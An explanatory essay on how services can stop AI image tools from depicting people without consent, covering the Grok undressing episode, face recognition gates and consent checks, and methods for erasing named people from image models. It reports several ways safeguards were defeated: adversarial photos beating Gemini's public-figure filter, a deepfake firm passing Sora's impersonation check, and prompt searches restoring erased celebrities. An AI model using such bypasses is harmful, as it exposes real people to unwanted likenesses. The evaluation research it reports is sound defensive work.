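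Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the companies left out standard industry safeguards and then misled the public about the protections they had. Virginia cites the instruction to "assume good intent" in Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release and adequate filtering of prompts and outputs. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Both complaints rely heavily on the press investigations, so they add little independent evidence about how often the safeguards failed.

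In Europe the main cases were still unresolved late in the year. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In December Vergnolle described the investigation as a critical test of the act. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began its own inquiry on 12 January and was still issuing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make clothed people appear undressed, took effect in the first week of December.

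Data protection investigations are more relevant to private individuals, because European data protection law covers people's photos whether or not they are well known, and it doesn't require the altered picture to be sexual. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that the Irish regulator is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's personal data and had built in suitable safeguards. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

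### Muse Image and the username

Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026 in its Meta AI assistant, Instagram and WhatsApp. A user could tag a public Instagram account in a prompt and generate pictures of its owner. TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026) reports that Meta included every public account by default and didn't notify people when someone used their photos. Owners could opt out in Instagram's settings or make their accounts private, but opting out didn't delete pictures others had already made.

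This feature removed the accidental protection people had if they were too obscure for a model to have learned their faces. Unlike a typed name, a username points to an account with photos, and the service can give a few of these to the model as reference images. The model can then draw someone whose face was not in its training data. The username also identifies which person the user means, even if thousands of people share a name like Anna Schmidt. Users who upload a photo themselves have to find one first, but here the service found the photos for them.

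The performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the talent agency CAA and several actors objected. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* that Meta withdrew the feature three days after launch, saying it had "missed the mark". The company said it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content. According to Moon (2026) in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*, Meta switched off the ability to depict any public account a user mentioned.

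An opt-out setting works only for people who know about it. Suppose that 1,000 people have public accounts, that 400 of them would object to strangers generating pictures of them, and that one person in twenty ever opens the setting. If the service includes everyone by default, 380 of the 400 objectors remain available to strangers, and without notifications most of them would have no reason to look for the setting. If the service asks first and one willing person in twenty says yes, it includes 30 of the 600 who wouldn't mind and none of the objectors. That makes the feature much less useful, which is presumably why a company would prefer to include everyone by default.

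### Which failures were choices?

Much of the Grok episode came down to product decisions, because the technology of January 2026 was well able to refuse these requests. Reuters ran identical or nearly identical prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. But the test was unusually easy, because the reporters said that the person in the photo had not agreed, which is information a filter normally lacks. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague has no reason to mention it. Reports from December 2025 of users getting bikini edits from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots suggest that those companies' safeguards did less well when users didn't mention the lack of consent.

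X and Meta also had information that a service usually lacks when it receives an uploaded photo. X had a record of which account had posted a picture and which account was asking to change it, so it could have accepted edits only from the original poster, without face recognition. This would have stopped most direct edits by strangers, along with some harmless jokes between friends, although a user could still have saved the photo and reposted it. Meta had a named owner for every account and could have asked each owner before including them.

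Neither rule would fully solve the problem. A public account often contains pictures of friends, children and passers-by, and its owner can't consent on their behalf. Some accounts impersonate people or consist entirely of photos of someone else. To protect those people, the service would have to identify who is in each picture.

The restrictions on X appear to have greatly reduced the number of sexualized images Grok posted there, although none of these sources published a full count from before and after. AI Forensics' figures allow a rough estimate. If verified users carried on at their earlier pace, the paywall cut the number of images by 78%. If the share showing people in minimal attire then fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images dropped by about 96% overall. Both assumptions could be wrong, since some users may have subscribed to continue, but the drop would still be large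 under less favourable ones.

That estimate covers only Grok's public account on X, where outsiders could count its replies. Images made in the app or on the website stay private unless someone shares them. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content involved nudity or sexual activity. It was still finding sexualized images of people on 20 January, so the capability remained, but without an earlier count for comparison, nobody can say how many users moved from X to the app or website.

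Undressing apps and forums for fake pornography existed long before Grok could edit photos, so anyone determined to make such pictures already could. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest of these forums, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The comparison is loose, because videos take more work than pictures and neither figure includes private use of undressing apps. Still, the size of the difference suggests that many of the people involved would not have looked for a specialised tool, and made the pictures because they only had to post a reply.

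## Can face recognition tell a service whom not to depict?

X and Meta could have tied a photo to the account that posted it. When someone uploads a picture from their phone, a service usually has no such link and has to identify the people in it from the picture itself. Some services do this with a face recognition gate, which compares the faces in a photo with stored faces before the service makes or shows an image.

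### How a gate works

Suppose a user uploads a photo of two people at a barbecue and asks the service to put them in a courtroom. Detection software finds, crops and aligns the two faces. A neural network turns each face into an embedding, and the service scores how close that embedding is to one or more stored embeddings. If a score reaches the threshold, the service counts the face as a match. It then allows or blocks the request, depending on why it stored those embeddings.

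The system's owner chooses the threshold to suit its own policy, as Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches, but it also makes the system miss more genuine matches.

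A service can run face recognition on the uploaded photo, the finished image or both. Checking the upload takes less computation because the service can refuse before generating anything, and it gives the software a real photo to work with. If the user types a name instead of uploading a photo, the service can only check the finished image, where the software has to match a face that a model generated. Such faces are often imperfect copies, so a service that requires a close match could let through pictures that the subject's friends would recognise at once.

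An output check also runs on faces that belong to nobody. Someone who asks for "a woman on a beach" gets an invented face, but if the service compares it with enough stored faces, one will probably look similar.

### Three sets of stored faces

A provider can build a blocklist of public figures by collecting their photos, then refuse requests that match those photos. The people on the list don't have to do anything.

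A register would let private people ask for protection by submitting their own faces, and the service would refuse to depict anyone whose face matched one on the register. The service would have to verify the identity of each person who signed up, because otherwise someone could register a politician's face to prevent satire, or a former partner's face to stop her from editing her own photos. It would also need a way to let registered people edit pictures of themselves.

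With a consent check, a service blocks photos of real people unless the person shown has agreed. That person agrees by making a short recording, called a live capture, with a phone or computer camera. A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo or a replayed video. The service then compares the face in the uploaded photo with the one in the live capture.

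With a blocklist or a register, the service doesn't know whose face it has received, so it has to search the whole database. In a consent check, the user has already claimed who is in the photo. If the user claims it shows Anna, the service only has to compare it with Anna's live capture, even if it stores millions of others.

The same error also has opposite effects in these designs:

| | Blocklist or register | Consent check |
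|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per face | One for every stored face | One |
| Effect of a wrong match | Refuses a permitted picture | Allows a picture of someone who didn't agree |
| Effect of a missed match | Allows a picture of a protected person | Refuses a picture of someone who agreed |

If a photo is too blurred to match anyone, a register lets the request through, while a consent check blocks it. The consent check is therefore safer for the person in the photo but more annoying for honest users.

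### Why long lists cause wrong matches

Let f be the false match rate and N the number of stored faces. A comparison with a stranger's face correctly finds no match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N are correct with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The chance of at least one wrong match is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses this formula and notes that the result is close to N × f when N × f is small. With a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of a wrong match grows as follows:

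| Stored faces | Chance of a wrong match per uploaded face | Wrong matches per million faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 632,000 |

The last column counts uploaded faces that match at least one stored face by mistake. A consent check makes only one comparison, as in the first row, however many people use the service.

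Grother gives the example of a casino that watches for 500 known cheats. At the same false match rate and with 10,000 visitors a day, it can expect five false alarms a day, few enough for staff to check. An image service with a blocklist of 10,000 people and a million uploaded faces a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day. Reviewers would also make many mistakes because, according to Grother, software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces.

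Group photos make a wrong match more likely. If someone uploads a picture of five people to a service with a register of 100,000 faces, the service makes 500,000 comparisons, and the chance of at least one wrong match is 39%.

A provider can offset the higher risk of wrong matches from a longer list by raising the match threshold. To keep the chance of a wrong match at about 1% with a million stored faces, it would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million. The gate would then miss more of the people it was meant to protect.

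The formula doesn't fit every product. According to NIST, most search algorithms compare a face with each stored face in turn, but a significant minority work differently, and some of those keep the chance of a wrong match roughly constant as the database grows. A provider would therefore have to test its own system to learn the real rate. The assumption of independence is also imperfect. A woman who closely resembles someone in the register will probably match on every upload, so some users would be wrongly refused repeatedly.

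### How accurate are current systems?

NIST's tests show that large searches can be much more accurate than the last row of the table suggests. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people who were in the database, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people not in it gave a wrong match.

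The technology has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, says it came first in most scenarios in NIST's latest tests, including searches of 12 million people's mugshots. It also reports over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry made in searches with visa and border photos. By the formula, a search of 12 million faces would give a wrong match only once in 1,000 searches if the false match rate were about one in 12 billion. The 63% in the table therefore reflects one threshold setting, and good software with a strict threshold can do far better.

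People pose for mugshots and visa photos, though, while image services receive party snapshots. Grother says a search with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the database, their stored photo isn't too old, and the new photo is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. Those limits have loosened. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with later photos. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when his face was in shadow or turned 90 degrees from the camera. This test of one man doesn't give an error rate, but it suggests that a snapshot is often good enough for a match.

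Very small faces are still a problem. Grother shows that a poor photo can cause false matches as well as missed ones. An image of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's photo, and turning the head raises both kinds of error. A gate that checks everyone in the background of a street scene would have to handle many such faces. If it skipped them, it would not protect someone whom friends recognise from their build and coat.

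Face recognition can also fail as people age. Grother reports that one algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when the photo on file, taken in their early teens, was ten years old. Teenagers may be among the people with most reason to join a register, but they would have to update their photos regularly.

#### Differences between groups

A 2019 NIST report, summarised by Grother, found that false matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, old people and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that some algorithms give strangers from certain groups higher similarity scores even when the pictures are excellent, possibly because the training data included too few people from those groups. Missed matches depend more on photography. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin, or point at a tall person from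 too low an angle.

False match rates can differ widely between demographic groups. Grother reports on an algorithm set to an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. When it compared men aged 20 to 35 with others from the same country, it wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 for men born in Poland and one in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. In a separate test of database searches, the researchers set the threshold so that about one search in 500 gave a wrong match for Eastern European women. At that threshold, one algorithm gave a wrong match in one search in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

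The number of wrong matches also depends on who is in the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the first group and one in 10 million within the second, and people never match across groups. If the service searches for 1,000 people from each group, it can expect about 200 wrong matches in the first group and eight in the second, even though the first group is smaller.

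With a register, these differences would cause more wrong refusals for people in the affected groups, even when they edited their own portraits. With a consent check, a stranger could pass as them. Grother advises system owners to avoid algorithms with large differences between groups and to monitor errors after launch.

### Gates already in use

Scenario, a platform that offers other companies' image and video models, screens for public figures when customers use Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, two video models from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. According to Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, the platform checks reference images and video frames for the faces of well-known people before it sends anything to ByteDance, and stops the job if it finds a match. A separate check may examine the finished video and its soundtrack. The face check doesn't protect private individuals, because it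 has nothing to match their faces against.

OpenAI has made a similar distinction between public figures and private individuals. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, forbids users from editing pictures of any real individual without explicit consent. It also offers a form for asking the company not to generate images of a person, but only public figures can use it for themselves.

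Even protections for famous people are unreliable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that altered photos of public figures got past Gemini 3 Image's public-figure protection in 86% of cases.

ByteDance has restricted reference images of people in general, not just of celebrities on a list. According to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026), the founder of a Chinese media company uploaded a photo of his face to Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The model produced a voice almost identical to his, although he had given it no recording. ByteDance then stopped accepting realistic photos and videos of people as references on its Jimeng platform. It also added a live verification step in its Jimeng and Doubao apps for users who wanted a digital avatar.

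The model later began accepting photos of real people again, with a consent check. ComfyUI's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation* describes the check in ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows. The user uploads a portrait and receives a link to a liveness check, which takes less than 30 seconds. Once it succeeds, the system issues an ID for the verified person. The user can then add new photos under that ID without another live check if the face matches the original verification.

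This design protects private individuals because it refuses real faces by default, whether or not the system recognizes them. APIYI, which resells access to the model, says in its documentation that users can't directly use a realistic photo of a real person as a reference. The person shown has to complete the liveness check. The system may also block an invented face because it looks real.

The reusable ID saves time but makes it less clear which pictures a person has consented to. An actor might verify her face for one advertisement, and the producer could later add other photos of her under the same ID to make a new video. The face match would confirm that the photos showed the same woman, but not that she had agreed to the new video. A service could address this by asking her to approve each project or each finished video.

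### What happened to Sora's consent feature

OpenAI gave people more control of this kind in Sora, its video app. A user could record their face and voice to create a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says the owner decided who could use the character and could withdraw access at any time. The owner could also see and delete every video that included it, including other people's drafts. Optional restrictions limited embarrassing situations and major changes to the owner's appearance.

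These controls depended on the right person having created the character. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reports that Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past the impersonation safeguards within 24 hours. It succeeded with everyone it tried to impersonate, all of them well-known people such as CEOs and entertainers. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, said "any smart 10th grader" could have worked out the tools. The company gains from such warnings, but its success with every target is strong evidence that the check was weak at launch.

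A low false match rate limits how often a stranger passes because they happen to look like someone else. It doesn't stop an impostor who presents a convincing fake of the right face, because the comparison correctly finds a match. Only the liveness check can expose that fraud.

People also got around the consent system without creating a character. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that the actor's face and voice appeared in Sora videos although he had not opted in. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards against copying people's voices and likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Cranston, his union and talent agencies issued a joint statement about this on 20 October 2025, but a private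 individual has no union or agency to take up the matter.

At launch, OpenAI's Sora app restricted uploads of photos that showed real people, but by March 2026 users could turn photos of friends and relatives into videos if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI said it applied stricter content rules to these videos than to those made with characters, and even stricter rules to images of children. An attestation gives OpenAI grounds to suspend a user who lied, but no way to detect the lie. It is also unlikely to deter a former partner who has already decided to make a humiliating video.

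OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and developers' access ends on 24 September. Sora therefore offers only a short record of how a consent feature worked at scale, and OpenAI's account of the feature gives no rates for impersonation or wrongful refusal.

### Must a service store everyone's face?

A register large enough to protect everyone would be a serious privacy risk. If someone stole it, the people in it could not change their faces as they would a password. A government or an abusive employee might also use it to identify people in photos unrelated to image generation.

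A smaller register doesn't remove this problem. To find out whether a woman in an uploaded photo is registered, the service has to compute an embedding of her face and search for a match. It would therefore scan everyone in users' photos to protect the few who signed up. Each refusal would also let a user infer that the person in the photo had probably registered.

European law makes such a search hard to justify. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. People can consent when they join a register or make a live capture, but a bystander in somebody else's holiday photo has had no chance to. A provider could rely on the exception for substantial public interest only if it had a basis in EU or national law.

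Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems that build face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. A provider therefore couldn't fill a universal register by scraping everyone's profile photos, even if it only meant to protect the people in them.

The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy. Illinois has one of the strictest state laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must inform the person in writing and get a written release. The company must destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for damages, which makes it risky to scan bystanders who have signed nothing. Texas also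 requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can sue.

Regulators can also act when a company uses face recognition carelessly. Grother cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2023 the FTC banned the chain for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. An image service that wrongly refuses an edit does less harm than a shop that treats a customer as a thief, but it could make false matches far more often.

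#### Can a gate keep less data?

An opt-in register would store only the faces of people who wanted protection. This would avoid the objection to a compulsory database, but it wouldn't protect people who don't know about the register. Meta's opt-out setting for Muse Image had the same weakness. Many people would discover the register only after someone had made a picture of them, and they might have to join a separate one for every service.

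Matching on the user's device suits a consent check better. A phone could compare the photo with a live capture of its owner and send the service only the result, so the face data would never leave the phone. Phones already make such comparisons when they unlock. Grother cites Apple's claim that Face ID has a false match rate of about one in a million, although Apple warns that the rate is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. The service would still need proof that the result came from genuine software on the phone of the person shown, because the requester has a reason to fake the result.

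Using the same approach for a register would mean sending the protected people's embeddings to every user's device, including the devices of the people they want protection from. Encryption might allow a comparison without revealing the stored faces, but the provider would still have to run a large search for each photo.

In all three designs, a provider can also delete the embedding of the uploaded face as soon as the comparison ends. It can't delete the embeddings stored in a register without ending the protection. With a consent check, it can delete the live capture after one job, but the person then has to make a new one for the next job.

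That inconvenience matters to professional users. In a comment on ComfyUI's announcement, a visual effects producer asked why an actor's written consent was not enough and whether the actor would have to come back for every new photo. The reusable ID avoids repeated visits, but the system must keep some record of the actor's face to compare with new photos. The producer also objected that actors would have no control over a company that held their biometric data.

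### Twins, families and people without a visible face

Even a well-designed face recognition check has trouble telling identical twins apart, and they make up about 0.7% of the US population according to Grother. If one twin joined a register of people not to be depicted, the other would probably be unable to edit her own photos. In a consent check, one twin could approve pictures of the other. A service could make exceptions through verified accounts, but it would then be relying on the account rather than the face to distinguish the twins.

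A strict consent check would be hard to apply to group photos because everyone in the picture would have to agree. Few users would ask 40 wedding guests for consent before brightening a picture. Even for smaller groups, if each person had an independent 90% chance of agreeing and completing the check, a photo of five people would pass only 59% of the time, and one of ten people 35%.

The service could instead ask for consent only from people whose faces or bodies the edit would change. That would allow many ordinary corrections, but it would miss edits that misrepresent people by changing only their surroundings. For example, if a user replaces the background of an office party with a political rally, everyone in the photo appears to be at the rally.

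Another reader of ComfyUI's post asked about using a photo of their grandmother. Under the rule that APIYI describes, the grandmother would have to complete the liveness check herself. If she had died, nobody could do it for her. A parent could approve an edit of a young child, but a face match can't show that an adult is the child's parent. Services could accept other evidence, such as documents or a relative's verified account, but each exception would give impostors another way to get approval.

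Face recognition has nothing to compare when no face is visible. A blocklist or register would normally let such a picture through, even if the person had a distinctive tattoo that all their colleagues knew. NIST evaluates tattoo recognition separately, but a service using tattoo recognition would have to collect images of tattoos as well as faces, and someone else might have the same design.

A consent check could close part of this gap by refusing any photo in which it detects a person but can't verify a face. It would then reject photos of a hiker seen from behind, a crowd at a concert and a mother holding a baby whose face is turned away. It would still miss a likeness that a user creates from a written description alone.

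## How is a person erased from an image model, and how completely?

Unlike a face recognition gate, which is meant to keep certain pictures from reaching the user, concept erasure changes the image model itself so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, such as a named person. If erasure works, typing the name no longer gives a likeness, even with no filter running, and the provider doesn't have to scan anyone's face. Researchers test it on celebrities because a name can be erased only if the model has learned to link it to a face.

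### What happens when someone types a name

Suppose a user asks Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "Anne Hathaway reading in a café". This open-weight model dates from 2022, but much erasure research still uses it. A separate neural network, the text encoder, splits the sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of numbers for each. These numbers depend on context, so the ones for "café" also contain some information about the earlier name.

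The image network then uses the text at many denoising steps, through layers that *TRACE* (2025) describes as cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a token's numbers by two grids of weights to get a "key" and a "value". It compares every region of the unfinished picture with the keys to determine how much each token matters there, then gives that region a mixture of the values in those proportions. Where a face is forming, the tokens of the name matter a lot, and their values push the region toward Hathaway's features.

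At each step, Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the user's prompt. The software multiplies this difference, often by 7.5, so that the picture follows the prompt closely.

Researchers can break the link between a name and a face by retraining the model to change its predictions, editing the weights that produce keys and values, or changing the text encoder.

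### Retraining the model to steer away

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced a method called ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It needs the person's name but no photos. ESD starts with two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Whenever the trained copy receives the name, it has to match a target computed from the frozen copy. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the target like this:

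target = ε\*(x, t) − η[ε\*(x, c, t) − ε\*(x, t)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, t is the denoising step and c is the name. The frozen copy predicts the noise ε\*(x, t) with an empty prompt and ε\*(x, c, t) with the name, so the bracket contains the name's effect. The target subtracts this effect, which normal generation adds, and the number η sets the strength of the erasure. Training reduces the squared difference between the trained copy's prediction and the target.

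A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses just one. If the frozen copy predicts 2.0 with an empty prompt and 2.5 with the name, the name's effect is 0.5, and with η = 1 the target is 1.5. During generation, the original model would use 2.0 + 7.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. The edited model would use 2.0 + 7.5 × (−0.5) = −1.75, assuming its prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed. The name now moves the picture away from Hathaway's face by the same amount that it used to move it closer.

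ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits erasing things that users ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing things that can appear without being named, such as nudity.

The target specifies what to move away from but not what to draw instead, so the edited model might draw a different woman in the café, or a café with nobody in it. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless prompt to specify the replacement. It measures the distance from the edited model's prediction for the name to the frozen model's prediction for the harmless prompt (d₁) and to the frozen model's prediction for the name (d₂). Training reduces max(0, d₁ − ηd₂), which moves the edited model's prediction toward the harmless picture and away from the person.

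### Editing the link between words and pictures

UCE, short for unified concept editing, replaces this training with one calculation. It changes only the weights that turn text into keys and values. Let W₀ be the old weights and W the new ones. Let e be the encoder's numbers for the erased name, s the numbers for a substitute such as "a woman", and k the numbers for each name the model should keep. The calculation finds the W that makes this sum as small as possible:

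‖We − W₀s‖² + Σ‖Wk − W₀k‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The first term makes the erased name act like the substitute. The second keeps the other names working as before, and the third discourages unnecessary change. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the best W directly. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) gives the erasing and preserving terms equal weight and sets λ to 0.5.

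After the edit, "Anne Hathaway" produces roughly the keys and values that "a woman" used to produce, so the model should draw some woman reading in a café. The second term preserves the keys and values only for names on the list to keep. For other names, only the general preference for small changes limits the edit's effect.

MACE is designed to erase many concepts at once. It combines this kind of calculation with LoRA training, according to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

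### Changing the text encoder

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrained only the text encoder, not the image network. For each celebrity, they had a language model write ten prompts containing their name, plus five versions of each prompt that kept the scene but removed the person.

A small network called a discriminator learns to tell, from the encoder's numbers, whether a token came from a prompt with the name or without it. Meanwhile, the encoder trains to make the two kinds of token indistinguishable. It also trains to keep its numbers for prompts without the name close to their original values. In the café example, the image network would receive numbers like those for a request without the name. The training takes about five seconds on one data-centre chip, compared with about 40 minutes for ESD and two seconds for UCE.

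TEA changes the numbers for every token because context spreads information about the name to the other tokens in the sentence. When Farashah and colleagues erased nudity by changing only the words that referred to it, one set of hostile prompts succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when they changed every token.

They also prove a limit on how often the erased person can appear:

P(person | prompts with the name) ≤ P(person | prompts without it) + d/2

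The quantity d measures how well the best classifier in a suitable class can separate the encoder's numbers for the two kinds of prompt. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). The image network receives the prompt only as these numbers, so if they are the same for both kinds of prompt, it can't respond to the two differently. The limit applies only to prompts from the range being compared, and training reduces d but may not bring it to zero.

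### Testing with a celebrity detector

Researchers test an edited model by generating pictures from prompts that contain the erased person's name, then running a celebrity detector on the pictures. Farashah and colleagues use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which covers about 2,300 famous people. They count a picture as a failed erasure if the detector's top match is the erased person. They also generate pictures of other celebrities, whom the detector should still recognise.

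General quality needs separate measures. Researchers generate pictures from thousands of everyday captions and usually report two scores. FID compares the statistics of the generated pictures with those of a reference set, and a lower score is better. The CLIP score estimates how well each picture fits its caption.

The detector can't recognise anyone in a picture without a face, so every such picture counts as a successful erasure. A method can get a good score by damaging the model's ability to draw people. To expose this, Farashah and colleagues also report the share of pictures in which the detector finds a face. After ESD, that share was between 66.0% and 73.6%, so more than a quarter of the pictures would have passed even if every face had been a perfect likeness. The share stayed above 98% after UCE and was at least 96.8% after TEA.

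Like any face check, the detector could still pass a picture that fans would identify from the hair, build and clothes.

### How often does the erased person still appear?

Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using MACE's benchmark. For each setting, they generated 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 of 100 other people. With TEA, the detector recognised the erased person in at most two of the 250 pictures (under 1%) in each setting. Two in 250 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

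The detector recognised the other celebrities in 89.8% of pictures from the unedited model. That share fell to 89.7% after one person was erased and 82.6% after ten were. The one-person test erased Melania Trump, who wasn't among the ten, so some of the drop may reflect who was erased rather than how many.

GLoCE, an earlier method that adds a small module to the model for each erased person, spared other celebrities better. It left the erased ones recognisable in 5.2% of pictures after five or ten erasures. It nevertheless scored slightly higher than TEA on the benchmark's overall measure, which combines the success rates for erasing and keeping:

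2 × (share erased) × (share kept) / (share erased + share kept)

This measure treats both kinds of error alike, but to someone who wants to be forgotten, the 13 recognisable pictures in 250 matter more than a small loss in pictures of other celebrities.

These results come from ordinary prompts. Farashah and colleagues also ran two automated searches, with full access to each model, for prompts that would bring back the ten erased celebrities. The stronger search succeeded for 92% of pictures with ESD, 76% with UCE and 38% with GLoCE, but only 4% with TEA and 6% each with AdvUnlearn and DES, all three of which change the text encoder. This search used 50 pictures per method, so TEA's lead over AdvUnlearn and DES amounts to one picture. The gap between the encoder methods and the rest is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

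Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared five methods using 13 measures, covering erasure, preservation, speed, picture quality and social bias. The 206 concepts included 50 celebrities. Four methods ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the fifth, FMN, ran on version 2.1. These are the results for celebrities:

| Model | Erased person not recognised | Random other celebrities recognised | Similar celebrities recognised |
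|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 10.3% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| CA (concept ablation) | 71.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| ESD | 96.8% | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| UCE | 99.7% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| MACE | 97.3% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 9.5% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| FMN | 22.0% | 69.8% | 67.5% |

The detector fails to recognise the celebrity in about one in ten pictures from the unedited models, and these failures count as erasures. FMN hardly improves on that baseline, while ESD, UCE and MACE erase the person almost completely when the prompt contains the name.

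The test also used descriptions that avoid the name. MACE kept an erased everyday object out of 98.6% of pictures when the prompt named it, but only 70.5% when the prompt described it at length. The celebrity results show no such drop, but this isn't evidence that celebrities were erased more thoroughly, because even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to produce a recognisable celebrity in 92.5% of pictures from long descriptions. A newer model that follows descriptions better could do worse on this test after erasure.

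Wei and colleagues also report that edited models took 5 to 16 seconds per celebrity picture, up from about 2.5. But Farashah and colleagues found no slowdown with ESD or UCE, which is more plausible for methods that only change existing weights, because the model still does the same number of calculations.

### Damage to other people

Erasing one person can spoil pictures of others. In EMMA, ESD barely affected recognition of randomly chosen celebrities but cut recognition of similar ones from 82.2% to 68.6%. ChatGPT chose the five most similar celebrities for each erased person, so "similar" may mean a similar career as well as a similar face. UCE and MACE did little or no harm by this measure. After MACE, the detector recognised random celebrities more often than it did in pictures from the unedited model. There is no obvious reason why erasing one person would improve pictures of everyone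 else, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) explains why a single person is hard to erase cleanly. A broad concept such as nudity has a clear opposite, being dressed, whereas the model represents a particular person close to many similar concepts, and a large change meant for one can alter the others. Nguyen and colleagues therefore redirect the erased person to a nearby, more general concept, because pushing as far away as possible has no clear endpoint.

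The damage can be much worse on a newer model. Grebe and colleagues erased Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel, one at a time, from FLUX.1 dev, an open-weight model released in 2024. They then generated images of Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each person was recognisable. Before the edits, Gemini had recognised all five people every time.

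| Method | Einstein still recognised | Others recognised after erasing Einstein | Merkel still recognised | Others recognised after erasing Merkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1% | 55% | 0% | 68% |
| UCE | 0% | 77% | 0% | 73% |
| EraseFlow | 2% | 58% | 0% | 17% |
| GEM | 1% | 83% | 0% | 75% |

All four methods erased the target almost completely, so a test of erasure alone would rank them as equals. But after EraseFlow erased Merkel, only one in six of the model's pictures of Mandela, Clinton or Obama was recognisable. Since none of the three looks much like her, the edit seems to have spread to a wider group, perhaps world leaders or famous people in general. Even GEM, which did best, lost a quarter of the pictures of three people who were not its targets.

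A company that erased people on request would have to repeat such edits many times. The only evidence here on how losses build up comes from erasing small numbers of concepts, such as TEA's ten celebrities. Li and colleagues' success rate fell from 96.2% when they erased five concepts separately to 83.9% when they erased them together, and none of those concepts was a person. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) uses a larger test that erases 50 celebrities and checks 50 others.

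### Do the results apply to current models?

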